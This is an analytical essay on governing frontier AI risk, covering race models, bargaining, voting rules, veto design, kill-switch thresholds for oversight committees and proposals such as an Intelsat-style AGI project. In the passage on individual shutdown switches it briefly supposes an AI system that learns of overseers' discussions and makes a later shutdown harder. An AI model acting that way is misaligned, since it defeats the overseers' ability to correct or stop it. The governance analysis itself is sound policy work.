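For bargaining to protect safety, the parties need to know roughly what each stands to gain, trust that the others will keep their promises, and have some way of paying. The people in danger also have to be represented. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, falls well short. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, which could supply some of the information, but it doesn't require companies to publish the results. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no limit on speed. Gan describes no compensation for companies that hold back, and the signatories are mostly the firms that profit from the risk.

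*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) comes closer. In its model, any two racers may agree at any time on how to share intellectual property and the gains from joint work, and they set up ways to check on each other without a third party. This covers payment, information and part of the commitment problem, but a deal between two racers leaves out everyone else.

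### When the largest party pays for everyone

When a project endangers several outsiders, it is no longer obvious who should pay to stop the project. Suppose party 1 would again gain 15 and two outsiders would each lose 10. Either outsider could afford the payment alone, but each would rather the other made it, and the project goes ahead if both wait.

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) studied this problem in military alliances, where a public good such as deterrence protects every member regardless of who pays for it. They concluded that an alliance spends too little overall and that its larger members pay more than their proportional share. They supported this with data from NATO and the United Nations.

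We can see why by supposing that $q$ units of protection are worth $12\sqrt{q}$ to a large country and $4\sqrt{q}$ to a small one, and that each unit costs 1. Acting for itself, the large country buys 36 units, because any further unit would cost more than it is worth to that country. The small country would have bought 4 units alone, but it buys none because the large country has already bought 36. The large country therefore pays the whole bill, although the small one gets a quarter of the benefit. *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of lecture notes, gives the usual summary that "the small will exploit the large". Together, the two countries would do best with 64 units.

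*Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) sets out evidence against the theory and finds that, more than twenty years after Olson and Zeckhauser claimed that America's allies were free riders, it was still unclear what the claim meant. Still, the theory shows that a powerful party need not be the dangerous one, since it may pay for inspectors and safety research that nobody else would fund.

A larger party can be a protector or a threat, depending on whether its gains, its losses, or both grow with its size. If party 1 would lose 200 in the catastrophe instead of 100, its expected loss is 20, so it nets $-5$ and drops the project without being paid. If its gain also doubles, to 30, it nets $+10$ and demands more to stop. A large country with many citizens and little income from AI should behave like the big member of an alliance. A large AI company is more worrying because its profits grow with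 its market share, while its directors still stand to lose only their own lives.

One party can also play both roles. Zeckhauser's *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* applies the alliance argument to climate change, where countries differ in both how much they emit and how vulnerable they are. AI seems similar, since the states that could pay most for safety also host the leading developers.

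### Racing as the outside option

So far, party 1 has wanted to run its project for its own sake. AI developers also say they take risks because their rivals would otherwise get ahead. Their outside option is a race, and its value depends on what the others do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor in such a race may determine the outcome.

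*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. If $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

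Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, because the prize matters only if the project succeeds. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which has probability $1/n$. The team stops cutting when $se/\mu = 1/n$, so

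$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With $\mu = 1$ and complete enmity, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk at all, while five still run a 60% risk.

Knowledge can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and complete enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or every team's. Teams that discover they are close in capability cut more corners on safety. This complicates the case for shared governance, which consists partly of exchanging reliable information. In the model, though, the teams choose their safety levels only once, so they can't use what they learn to reward restraint.

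The political scientist Robert Trager co-developed two later models. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) study how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Stafford and colleagues (2022) model a race over time in which teams compete to deploy a risky technology and can learn more by waiting.

In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate $g$, slower than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$ and its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$. What the firms do depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes once AI has outrun safety:

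- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace by strategies that depend only on the current state of the race.
- Between that value and $(1-g)\alpha$, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, and each choice is stable if the other firm makes it too.
- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, racing under all circumstances is no longer stable, but keeping pace is.

In one example with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 1/2$, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is 0.9, both firms would prefer to keep pace with safety. But a leader that slows down until a rival determined to race catches up, and then races too, gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. So neither firm wants to slow down alone, although the leader would lose less than 2% of its payoff by doing so.

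Firms can also keep to a safe pace if each expects the other to race forever after any breach. The threat of this bad outside option helps sustain the agreement, but it only works with monitoring. If a firm can hide its progress for a while before deploying it, a moderate risk sustains restraint only when that delay is short. Information is therefore useful when firms can respond to it, which they cannot do in *Racing to the Precipice* because each chooses only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that at high risk, each firm would stop if and only if its rival stopped, and that poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give up.

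### Whether a large enough danger stops the race

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms become more willing to hold back as the danger grows. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, players race however large the catastrophe is. The payoffs in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* show how this can happen. The leader and the follower get

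$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D,$$

where $V$ is the prize, $S$ the follower's share of it, $\pi$ the chance that the system is safe, $D$ the damage from a disaster and $I$ the leader's cost of deployment. Leading is better than following whenever $(1-2S)\pi V > I$. The damage $D$ has dropped out, because each party suffers it whoever goes first.

As an invented example, let the follower's share be a quarter, the chance of safety 90%, the damage 100 and the cost 1. Each player wants to deploy first once the prize exceeds about 2.2, but the winner expects a net gain only once the prize exceeds about 16.3. Between those values, the players rush to deploy even though the winner expects to lose.

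The disagreement depends on whether holding back lowers the risk. If a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, the size of the possible catastrophe gives a developer no reason to hold back. It does give a reason if the rival might respond by slowing down, or if waiting gives safety research time to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to expect that waiting would help safety research, because developers who race spend less time at each level of capability and so make less safety progress before reaching the next one. The claim that no danger could stop a race therefore seems too strong, though it may describe how a developer reasons when it thinks it can't influence its rivals.

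*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. In the model, racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states race if they see little harm in losing control, and both pause out of self-interest if they see enough harm in it. In between, there are cases where each would pause if it trusted the other to. The party that needs restraining can also be the weaker one. In one case, the leading state pauses because it has a good chance of winning and fears catastrophe, while the weaker state races to overtake it.

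### Sharing control instead of racing

Critch and Krueger argue that teams race partly because they want some control over how people first use a powerful technology. If several parties can easily control a single system, for instance because it takes account of several users' beliefs and values, each has less need to build its own.

The race models give this claim considerable support. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects and mergers because fewer teams usually means less danger and shared aims reduce enmity. More teams can be safer, however, when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Suppose two teams with complete enmity both know that one leads by 0.4. The leader sets its safety at 0.4 to stop the other from challenging it, so the leader expects 0.4 and the follower nothing. If they merge, neither has to give up safety to compete, and they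 can share a success worth 1. Nash's formula gives the leader 0.7 and the follower 0.3.

The split is unequal, but the risk disappears completely because neither team wants the danger for its own sake. Even a deal that heavily favours the leader removes it. In the running example, by contrast, the danger came from something party 1 wanted, so a strong party 1 could preserve it. Sharing control is therefore a better remedy for risks that parties take because of each other than for risks they would take anyway.

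Gan models a race among three AI laboratories, each choosing how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In the main case, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the pace that maximises the labs' joint payoff, giving no weight to outsiders, development takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. If only one lab slows to the common pace, the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves.

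These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

Partial sharing helps less. With two labs instead of three, the risk in Gan's main case is 53%, still far above the 6% under a common rule. In Gan's analysis, if labs publish every discovery about capabilities immediately, none can get ahead, and all slow to the common pace. But if they publish late or keep some research private, they partly return to racing. A jointly controlled system would have the same weakness if its owners also kept private projects.

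The parties must share more equally if they can still race. A binding merger can work with a 70–30 split because the weaker team gives up the ability to race. If both parties keep that ability, the follower needs close to half. In the invented example with a prize and a follower, deployment at a loss becomes unattractive only when the follower's share reaches about 48%. A leader with a strong outside option is unlikely to offer that much, so a stable agreement is hardest to reach when one party is far ahead.

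Outside options also change after the parties sign. In the merger example, if the leader's advantage shrank from 0.4 to nothing, a new negotiation would give the follower half instead of 0.3. A leader that pauses while others continue loses bargaining power every month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) measures this by catch-up time, the number of months a leader could halt and stay ahead. In its model, the follower's AI can also cause a global catastrophe, so halting only the leader does not remove the danger.

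Critch and Krueger acknowledge that competition law complicates sharing control. They also suggest that an AI system serving a committee might need to predict how its members would deliberate if one of them were considering leaving to compete. To keep that member, the system would have to serve it at least as well as that member's own project could, so the system would have to offer the most to the member with the best prospects alone.

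## Voting rules, vetoes and the right to stop

Parties that have agreed to decide together still need a rule for turning their separate wishes into a decision. How cautious a unanimity rule is depends on which decision requires the unanimous vote. In the running example, the project is worth $+5$ to party 1 and $-10$ to party 2. If both must agree to start the project, party 2 refuses and it doesn't start. If the project is already running and both must agree to stop it, party 1 refuses and it continues. The parties, their interests and the unanimity rule are the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ because the default (what happens when the vote fails) is different.

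Weaker rules work the same way. If ten equal parties need seven votes to launch an AI system or to shut it down, any four of them can block either decision. A veto, which lets one party block a decision alone, therefore protects safety when it applies to launches, but when it applies to shutdowns it lets a risk-taker keep the system running. The parties can also keep the seven-vote rule and change the default. If the system's licence lapses every year unless seven parties vote to renew it, any four can stop the system at each renewal.

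Voting also discards information that a weighted sum keeps, because a vote records which side a party is on but not how much it stands to gain or lose. In the earlier case where six of ten parties gain 15 and all ten expect to lose 10, the joint value is negative, yet a simple majority launches the project by six votes to four. A two-thirds rule would correctly block it, because each loser loses twice as much as each winner gains on net. If the winners gained only 11, each would net 1, and even nine winners would gain less in total than one loser lost, so only a unanimity rule would give the right answer. The argument for a demanding rule is therefore strongest when the winners' net gains are small compared with the losers' losses.

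### The price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a person should want before knowing how later votes will go. They weighed the burdens that other people's decisions impose on an outvoted member, which fall as the rule requires more people to agree, against the time and effort of reaching a decision. In the chapter that Econlib reproduces as *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that if reaching a decision took no time or effort, a rational person would always want unanimity. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains that any rule short of unanimity lets some people impose burdens on others who haven't consented.

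The other cost, that of reaching a decision, rises with the share of the group that must agree. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, treats this cost as the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

In an invented example, a committee has ten members. Each expects to lose 12 for every member whose consent the rule doesn't require, and getting $k$ members to agree takes effort equivalent to a loss of $k^2$. The total is then $12(10-k) + k^2$, which is lowest at six members, where it comes to 84. Higher stakes move the best rule towards unanimity. If the expected loss rises from 12 to 20, unanimity has the lowest total, at 100, compared with 101 for nine members.

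This seems to support unanimity for anything that might kill everyone, but only if the danger lies in acting. When a dangerous system is already running, inaction harms the members who want to stop it, and every day of negotiation adds to the risk. The harm from being outvoted and the harm from delay should therefore be estimated separately for each kind of decision. A launch should need wide agreement, because a mistaken one may be irreversible and a month's delay is usually tolerable. A few members should be able to order a shutdown, because the members they overrule mostly lose revenue, while delay may be fatal.

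### Votes held and power held

States and companies rarely accept one vote each. They usually want votes in proportion to their money, population or use of the system, and people easily misjudge how much power these votes give.

John Banzhaf defined an index of voting power in a 1965 law review article, *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. According to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, he used the index to show that the voting system on a county board in New York was unfair. The web page *Banzhaf Power Index* explains that the index is based on the principle that power comes from the ability to change the outcome. To calculate it, we list every coalition with enough votes to win. A member is critical to a coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. A member's index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all members.

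Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* gives an example in which five members hold 7, 6, 3, 3 and 2 votes and need 16 to pass anything. Only six coalitions can win, and the two largest members are critical to all six. The members with 3 votes are each critical to two. The member with 2 votes is never critical, because no coalition is exactly one or two votes short without it. The members' power indices are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 0. The member with 7 votes therefore has no more power than the member with 6, and the member with 2 has no power despite holding nearly a tenth of the votes.

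The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but real members have allies and interests that make some coalitions more likely than others. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* is one of the scholarly works that criticise such measures. The index is still a useful check on a proposed treaty, because a member that is never critical under any pattern of votes will not become critical through diplomacy.

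### A switch for each overseer, or one for all

Critch and Krueger write that a committee overseeing a powerful AI system could require full consensus to shut it down, or could let any overseer order a shutdown alone. They think different systems may call for different arrangements. To reduce the risks that single institutions take, they suggest giving every member of a diverse committee the authority to start a shutdown. They compare this to a hiring committee, which will typically reject a candidate if one member objects strongly enough.

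Individual switches have another advantage if the system is intelligent enough to follow its overseers' discussions. They let a member who suspects that something is wrong shut the system down without proposing it to the others first. A member who had to propose a shutdown might hesitate, because if the others rejected the proposal and the system learned of it, the system could make a later shutdown harder.

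The main objection comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, who consider groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for the group, but each has only a rough estimate of the action's value. If the members act independently, the one with the most favourable estimate decides for everybody, and the larger the group, the further from the truth that estimate is likely to be. This is the unilateralist's curse. If each of $N$ members has a chance $p$ of wrongly favouring a harmful action, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

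$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Suppose the true value is $-1$ and the members' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single member makes a mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member makes a mistake is about 50% with four members and 79% with nine, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Adding more well-meaning AI developers, each free to release a system on its own judgement, makes a harmful release more likely, even without counting what any of them would earn from it.

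The unilateralist's curse applies to stopping a project as well as to starting one, so it doesn't support giving every member the power to stop. If each member can spoil a project alone, the most pessimistic member decides, and good projects fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues call the two cases formally equivalent and give the United Nations veto as an example of stopping.

We compare voting rules for a committee of nine, using the same errors as before. A good system has a true value of $+1$ and a bad one $-1$. Each member votes to stop the system if its own estimate of that value is negative.

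| Members needed to stop the system | Chance of stopping a good system | Chance of leaving a bad system running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | about 1 in 16 million |
| 3 | 16% | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 9 | about 1 in 16 million | 79% |

If leaving a bad system running is as harmful as stopping a good one, a simple majority is clearly best. But leaving a bad system running could be far worse. If it is a thousand times worse, and good and bad systems are equally common, the best rule lets any three members stop the system. If it is a million times worse, one member should be enough. Full consensus, the other arrangement that Critch and Krueger mention, is the worst choice in the table for any danger of this kind.

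These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the members' errors are independent. Nine overseers who all rely on the developer's safety report may all make the same mistake, and then three switches, or even nine, add much less protection than the table shows. Giving switches to people with separate sources of information would probably help more than changing the number required.

### When it is a mistake to stop

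How badly the curse affects stopping depends mostly on whether the others can undo a mistaken stop. If a majority can restart the system a week later, a mistaken stop by the most pessimistic member delays everyone by only a week. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder for reversible actions, but warn that members may waste effort by repeatedly undoing each other's work. A restart should need a vote, because if any member could restart the system alone, the most optimistic member would decide whether it runs.

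Stopping an AI system can do lasting harm, since by then it might run hospitals or power grids, or its main purpose might be to warn of other dangers. Even stopping everything at once can be unsafe. Critch and Krueger point out that a pilot's decision to take off is normally safe but would be very dangerous if air traffic controllers around the world were on strike. Similarly, a switch that halts only some of several connected systems could make it dangerous for the rest to keep running.

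Members who understand the curse can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. In one of the paper's calculations, each of two members should act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54, while each of four should act only if they estimate it at more than 1. Members of a large committee should likewise pull a switch only on clear signs of trouble. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this calculation, and one simpler norm they suggest is a majority vote among those able to act.

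They also see a problem with who would get to vote. Some parties may lack the ability to act only because they judged the action too dangerous to prepare for, so excluding them from the vote skews the result. A vote among the leading AI developers would leave out everyone who decided not to build such systems because of the risk, as well as the millions who would suffer from a mistake.

The paper also acknowledges that unilateral action has quite often led to progress, and discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. But past successes are weaker evidence about extinction risks, because no historical record can include a gamble that caused extinction. Ellsberg's case supports protecting people who raise an alarm, which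 is closer to stopping a project than to launching one.

So far we have assumed that everyone with a switch is honest, but a selfish member can threaten to use it. Suppose a perfectly safe system is worth 15 a year to its owner and nothing to another party that holds a switch. Under Nash's bargaining formula, the switch is worth 7.5 a year to that party. If eight outsiders each hold a switch, an equal nine-way split leaves the owner with less than 2. Critch and Krueger worry that a malicious holder could gain a great deal of leverage by threatening to shut down a system that society depends on. They would give access only to secure and trustworthy institutions and make it revocable.

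A member who threatens to stop the system can extort no more than the others would lose from the stop, so limiting the length of a stop limits the threat. If a member can halt the system for two weeks, after which the committee must vote to extend the halt, that member can demand at most two weeks' worth of benefits. Requiring three switches also means that an extortionist needs two accomplices. Critch and Krueger add that the danger of extortion is a reason not to create systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. That seems right, because a committee that can't switch a system off without causing such harm has lost most of its control over it, whatever its voting rule.

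### Who could decide in an "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed proposal for joint control in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Several countries would build it together in a body modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, which would have a monopoly if possible. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips.

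Members vote in proportion to their equity, or ownership share. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. The proposal reserves 10% for countries that keep to the project's limits on training AI, and later members can buy the remaining 23%. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions include what the AI's alignment targets should be (the basic goals and rules that developers train it to follow), when to deploy a model, and when to release its model weights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system and are unrelated to the parties' weights. For major decisions, the summary of the proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The attached draft treaty makes an important omission by requiring only two-thirds of the votes.

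These calculations assume that the other eight founders hold equal shares of about 1.9% each and that equity without voting rights is excluded from the total. The United States can then pass any ordinary decision alone, and nobody can pass anything without it. Its power over major decisions depends on how many other countries have bought shares. At the start, when only the founders vote, it has 52 of 67 points, or 78%, so under the draft treaty it could take every major decision alone. It would lose this power only once countries outside the founding group voted with more than 11 points. If all 100 points carried votes, the United States would need either all eight other founders or some votes from later members to pass a major decision.

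The founders' test is much more demanding. Six of the nine must agree, so the United States needs five others, and any four can block a deployment even if they hold less than 8% of the equity. Suppose only the founders vote and both tests apply. There are 93 winning coalitions. The United States is critical to all of them, and each other founder is critical to 35. That gives the United States a Banzhaf index of about 25%, compared with 100% under the draft treaty. (The lower figure flatters its partners a little, since the United States can still block everything by itself.)

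| Decision | Who can bring it about | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major decision, draft treaty, only founders voting | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major decision, both tests, only founders voting | The United States and any five other founders | The United States, or any four other founders |
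| Decrypting the model weights | Any six founders | Any four founders |
| Halting the data centres, if one founder's switch is enough | Any founder | Nobody |
| Halting the data centres, if all founders must act | All nine founders | Any founder |

The founders' test also gives safety most of its weight. Profits and votes both follow equity, so the countries that gain most from a risky deployment have the most influence in a two-thirds vote by equity. Consider a deployment worth 100, with each founding country expecting to lose 10 from the danger. The United States collects 52 and nets $+42$. Every other founder collects about 2 and nets about $-8$. The nine founders together have a net loss of 23. Under the draft treaty the United States could still go ahead, but the founders' test lets its partners refuse.

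Even then, the United States could buy the five votes it needs. Compensating five founders would cost about 41 and leave it slightly better off, while the other three would get nothing for their losses. Under a unanimity rule, it would have to compensate all eight at a cost of 65, and the deal would collapse. This illustrates Buchanan and Tullock's point that a majority can impose costs on the members it outvotes. In practice, though, the three could try to outbid the United States for a partner's vote.

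The effect of a veto depends on what happens by default when members disagree. Deployment is a major decision, so a new model is not deployed without agreement. But the list of major decisions doesn't include stopping a model after its deployment or continuing to train a more capable one, so the United States could presumably decide both alone. The project is supposed to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions for building more powerful systems, and adopting one requires a two-thirds vote. MacAskill leaves open whether training may continue before the members agree on a policy. If it may, a member that wants no policy only has to prevent agreement. The draft treaty also makes enforcement of the project's rules a major decision, so the United States could veto any action against itself unless the accused member loses its vote.

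The proposal relies on hardware to deal with that problem. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. The switches are meant to guard against an American attempt to seize control after the project has created AGI. They would fail if all nine founders had to agree to use them, since the United States would refuse. If one founder were enough, New Zealand could halt the whole project, and the partners would face the 79% in the table above. Requiring about three of the nine would fit the purpose better.

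If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that unlocking them requires six founders to agree. Any four founders could then block access without a vote. American negotiators would surely notice that six founders could also unlock the weights without the United States. Neither the encryption nor the switches would be worth much if the United States could disable the switches on its own territory or keep a decrypted copy of the weights.

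MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks it wouldn't join otherwise, and because a majority allows faster decisions. He wants the extra tests to place real limits on American power where it matters most. He admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and that the specifics are almost certainly wrong. He worries mainly that an international project would be a very unusual way to govern, that bureaucracy might lead to worse decisions, and that the project might concentrate power. He still tentatively prefers it to the other feasible options, mainly because a monopoly would leave time to slow down and no single country would control superintelligence.

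### The satellite consortium and the shareholder model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the early voting rules of Intelsat, an international satellite organization founded in 1964. Votes depended on telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of them and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so these decisions also needed some European votes.

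For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Those three countries could then meet it without European support. A deadline like this is sensible for satellites, where the main danger is deadlock. If the decision were whether to release a dangerous AI system, the party that wants to go ahead could benefit by waiting for the lower threshold. It would be safer to make permission harder to renew while doubts remain unresolved.

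In practice, Intelsat made most decisions unanimously. This is weak evidence that the small members had much influence. The United States may have changed its plans to satisfy them, or they may have gone along because they expected to lose. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but gave up the idea because their technology was too far behind.

American power did decline under new agreements that took effect in 1973. They capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and the American company that had managed the system lost that role. MacAskill proposes the same sequence, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. A bad early decision about satellites meant an inferior network, but the decision to deploy the first AGI could be the one that matters most for survival, and a fairer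 vote five years later might come too late to change it.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) prefers ordinary companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. The host government could still block a product or halt development, so nothing could go ahead unless both the company and the state agreed. He thinks this would be quicker to set up than a treaty body, and that established property law may be more trustworthy than new institutions.

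Bostrom's illustrative company has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 1% of the shares were in the top class and the rest in the bottom class, the top class would have 91% of the votes. Separating votes from profits in this way could improve safety if the extra votes went to people who face the danger but share little in the gains. Bostrom instead suggests that the top class might go to key parties as founder shares, and that the two higher classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

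Wide share ownership brings in many people with little to gain and everything to lose. But their voting power depends on how many shares they own, and a fund manager often votes for them. Bostrom cites an estimate that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. He values broad investment chiefly because it gives powerful people a reason to protect the company from seizure and rival states a reason not to race. Those are real benefits, but adding profit-seeking shareholders does little to make the company give safety more weight in its own decisions.

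Bostrom's most useful idea here is to give each of $M$ countries a cryptographic key, which it uses to send regular signed messages to the data centres. The data centres keep running only while at least $N$ messages arrive. With nine countries and a requirement of seven messages, any three can halt the system by staying silent. The system stops by default, so no country can keep it running by refusing to vote. Bostrom is concerned with investors' rights, and in his example any two-thirds of the countries can halt the data centres, which for nine countries means six. According to the earlier table, a lower number would be better for protection against a catastrophe.

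### Whether committees are too slow

The usual objection to shared governance is that committees are slow and often incompetent. Bostrom doubts that international organisations could run a competitive AGI project, and compares managing rapid AI progress to a military campaign, which needs commanders who can use their judgement. MacAskill lists an AI takeover caused by bureaucratic incompetence as one danger. A blunter objection is that no competent joint body exists, so whoever builds AGI first may have to act alone to prevent a disaster.

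Intelsat shows that a joint project can move quickly. Negotiators had almost no plan when the American law authorising the project passed in 1962, but they signed the agreements two years later. They were fast partly because the United States dominated and a single company, which had already ordered the first satellite, managed the project. The example therefore supports having specialists run a project while members vote on a short list of decisions, but it doesn't show that nine governments could manage AI research from day to day.

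Slow decisions matter much less if the right thing happens while the committee deliberates. Taking three months to approve a launch delays the benefits by that long, provided that no rival uses the time to launch something worse, but a shutdown process that takes three months may be useless. The committee can address this by agreeing in advance that a few members, or an official on duty, can order a temporary halt, which the full committee reviews afterwards.

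Even a launch veto is dangerous when safety requires somebody to act, such as by deploying a system that defends against an attack already under way. The members would have to authorise a narrow emergency response beforehand. The argument that a lone developer should act instead is harder to accept. If several developers might believe that they must act to save everyone, the first to act is likely to be the one that most overestimates its own system.

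## Experiments on whether groups pay to avert a shared loss

The models of bargaining and voting assume that parties work out what serves them and then do it. Real people may cooperate more or less than that, so researchers have run experiments with small groups and real money. In a collective-risk game, a group must jointly pay a target sum or risk losing the money its members have kept. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*.

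### Six players and a target of 120 euros

Each of six players starts with 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund, and nobody gets this money back. If the fund holds at least 120 euros at the end, the players take home whatever they have left. If it falls short, all six lose that money with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played with a 90% risk of loss, ten with 50% and ten with 10%.

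A player who gives a fair share of 2 euros a round ends with 20 euros if the group meets its target. If the group misses it, a player who gave nothing ends with an average of 4 euros when the risk of loss is 90%, 20 euros when it is 50%, and 36 euros when it is 10%. So at 90% everyone does far better if the group pays. At 50% the averages are equal, and only people who dislike gambling have a reason to pay. At 10% the group is better off keeping its money.

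Even at a 90% risk, a player's best choice depends on what the others do. If the other five give 20 euros each, the sixth keeps 20 euros by giving the same and can expect only 4 by giving nothing. But if the other five give nothing, the sixth can't reach 120 euros alone and would waste any money put in. Players may also be tempted to let others cover the gap. If one player gives nothing and the other five give 24 euros each, the free-rider leaves with 40 euros and the others with 16, still much more than the 4 each could expect by giving nothing. The worst result for the group is to fall just short. If it collects 114 euros, players have an average of 21 euros left and can expect to keep 2.10, less than if nobody had paid.

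Five of the ten groups reached the target at a 90% risk of loss, and the other five narrowly missed it. One group succeeded at 50% and none at 10%.

A common interest in avoiding a loss does not by itself lead a group to make the effort needed to avoid it. When the risk of loss was 90%, half of the groups failed, even though all six players in each group wanted to avoid the loss, had equal wealth and knew the odds.

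At a 10% risk of loss, even someone who gave all six players equal weight would have refused to pay, since the group could expect to keep 216 euros by doing nothing and only 120 by meeting the target. The result is therefore not evidence that people ignore small risks of disaster. Extinction would destroy far more than the savings in this game, so even a small risk of it could be worth paying to avert. For example, if each player also had 400 euros at stake in another account, paying would leave each player with 420 euros, while refusing would leave an average of 396. The experiment didn't test how groups behave in that case.

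Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) give a general rule for a simpler version of the game in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*. Each player chooses once whether to pay a fraction $c$ of an endowment $b$, and the risk of loss is $r$. Paying changes the player's expected payoff by

$$b\,(r \times \mathrm{Piv} - c),$$

where $\mathrm{Piv}$ is the chance that this one payment decides whether the group succeeds. If paying costs half of the endowment and the risk is 90%, a selfish player should pay only if that chance is above 56%. At a 10% risk, such a player should never pay.

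### Why some groups succeed

In later experiments, more than half of the groups have often reached the target. Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025) ran the game with 312 people in Bonn, mostly students, for *Cooperative climate action under background risk*. They replaced the 90% chance of losing everything with a guaranteed loss of 90%, and showed players a running total. Of 52 groups, 47 reached the target. Some groups also faced a 20% chance of losing their savings whatever they did. Theory predicted that this would make cautious people contribute less, but it had no clear effect on how many groups succeeded. The Bonn game differed from the original in several ways, so we can't tell which change helped, but the result does show that the original 50% success rate isn't fixed.

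In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti examined who pays by running the 90% game with 540 students in Nottingham, using pounds instead of euros. About 35% of the players gave less than the fair share of £20. Players' first-round contributions predicted their totals fairly well, and the low contributors didn't give more when the group was in trouble. Most groups reached the target anyway because other players covered the gap. In one group with four low contributors, one of the other two players gave £40, which left them with nothing, and the other gave £28.

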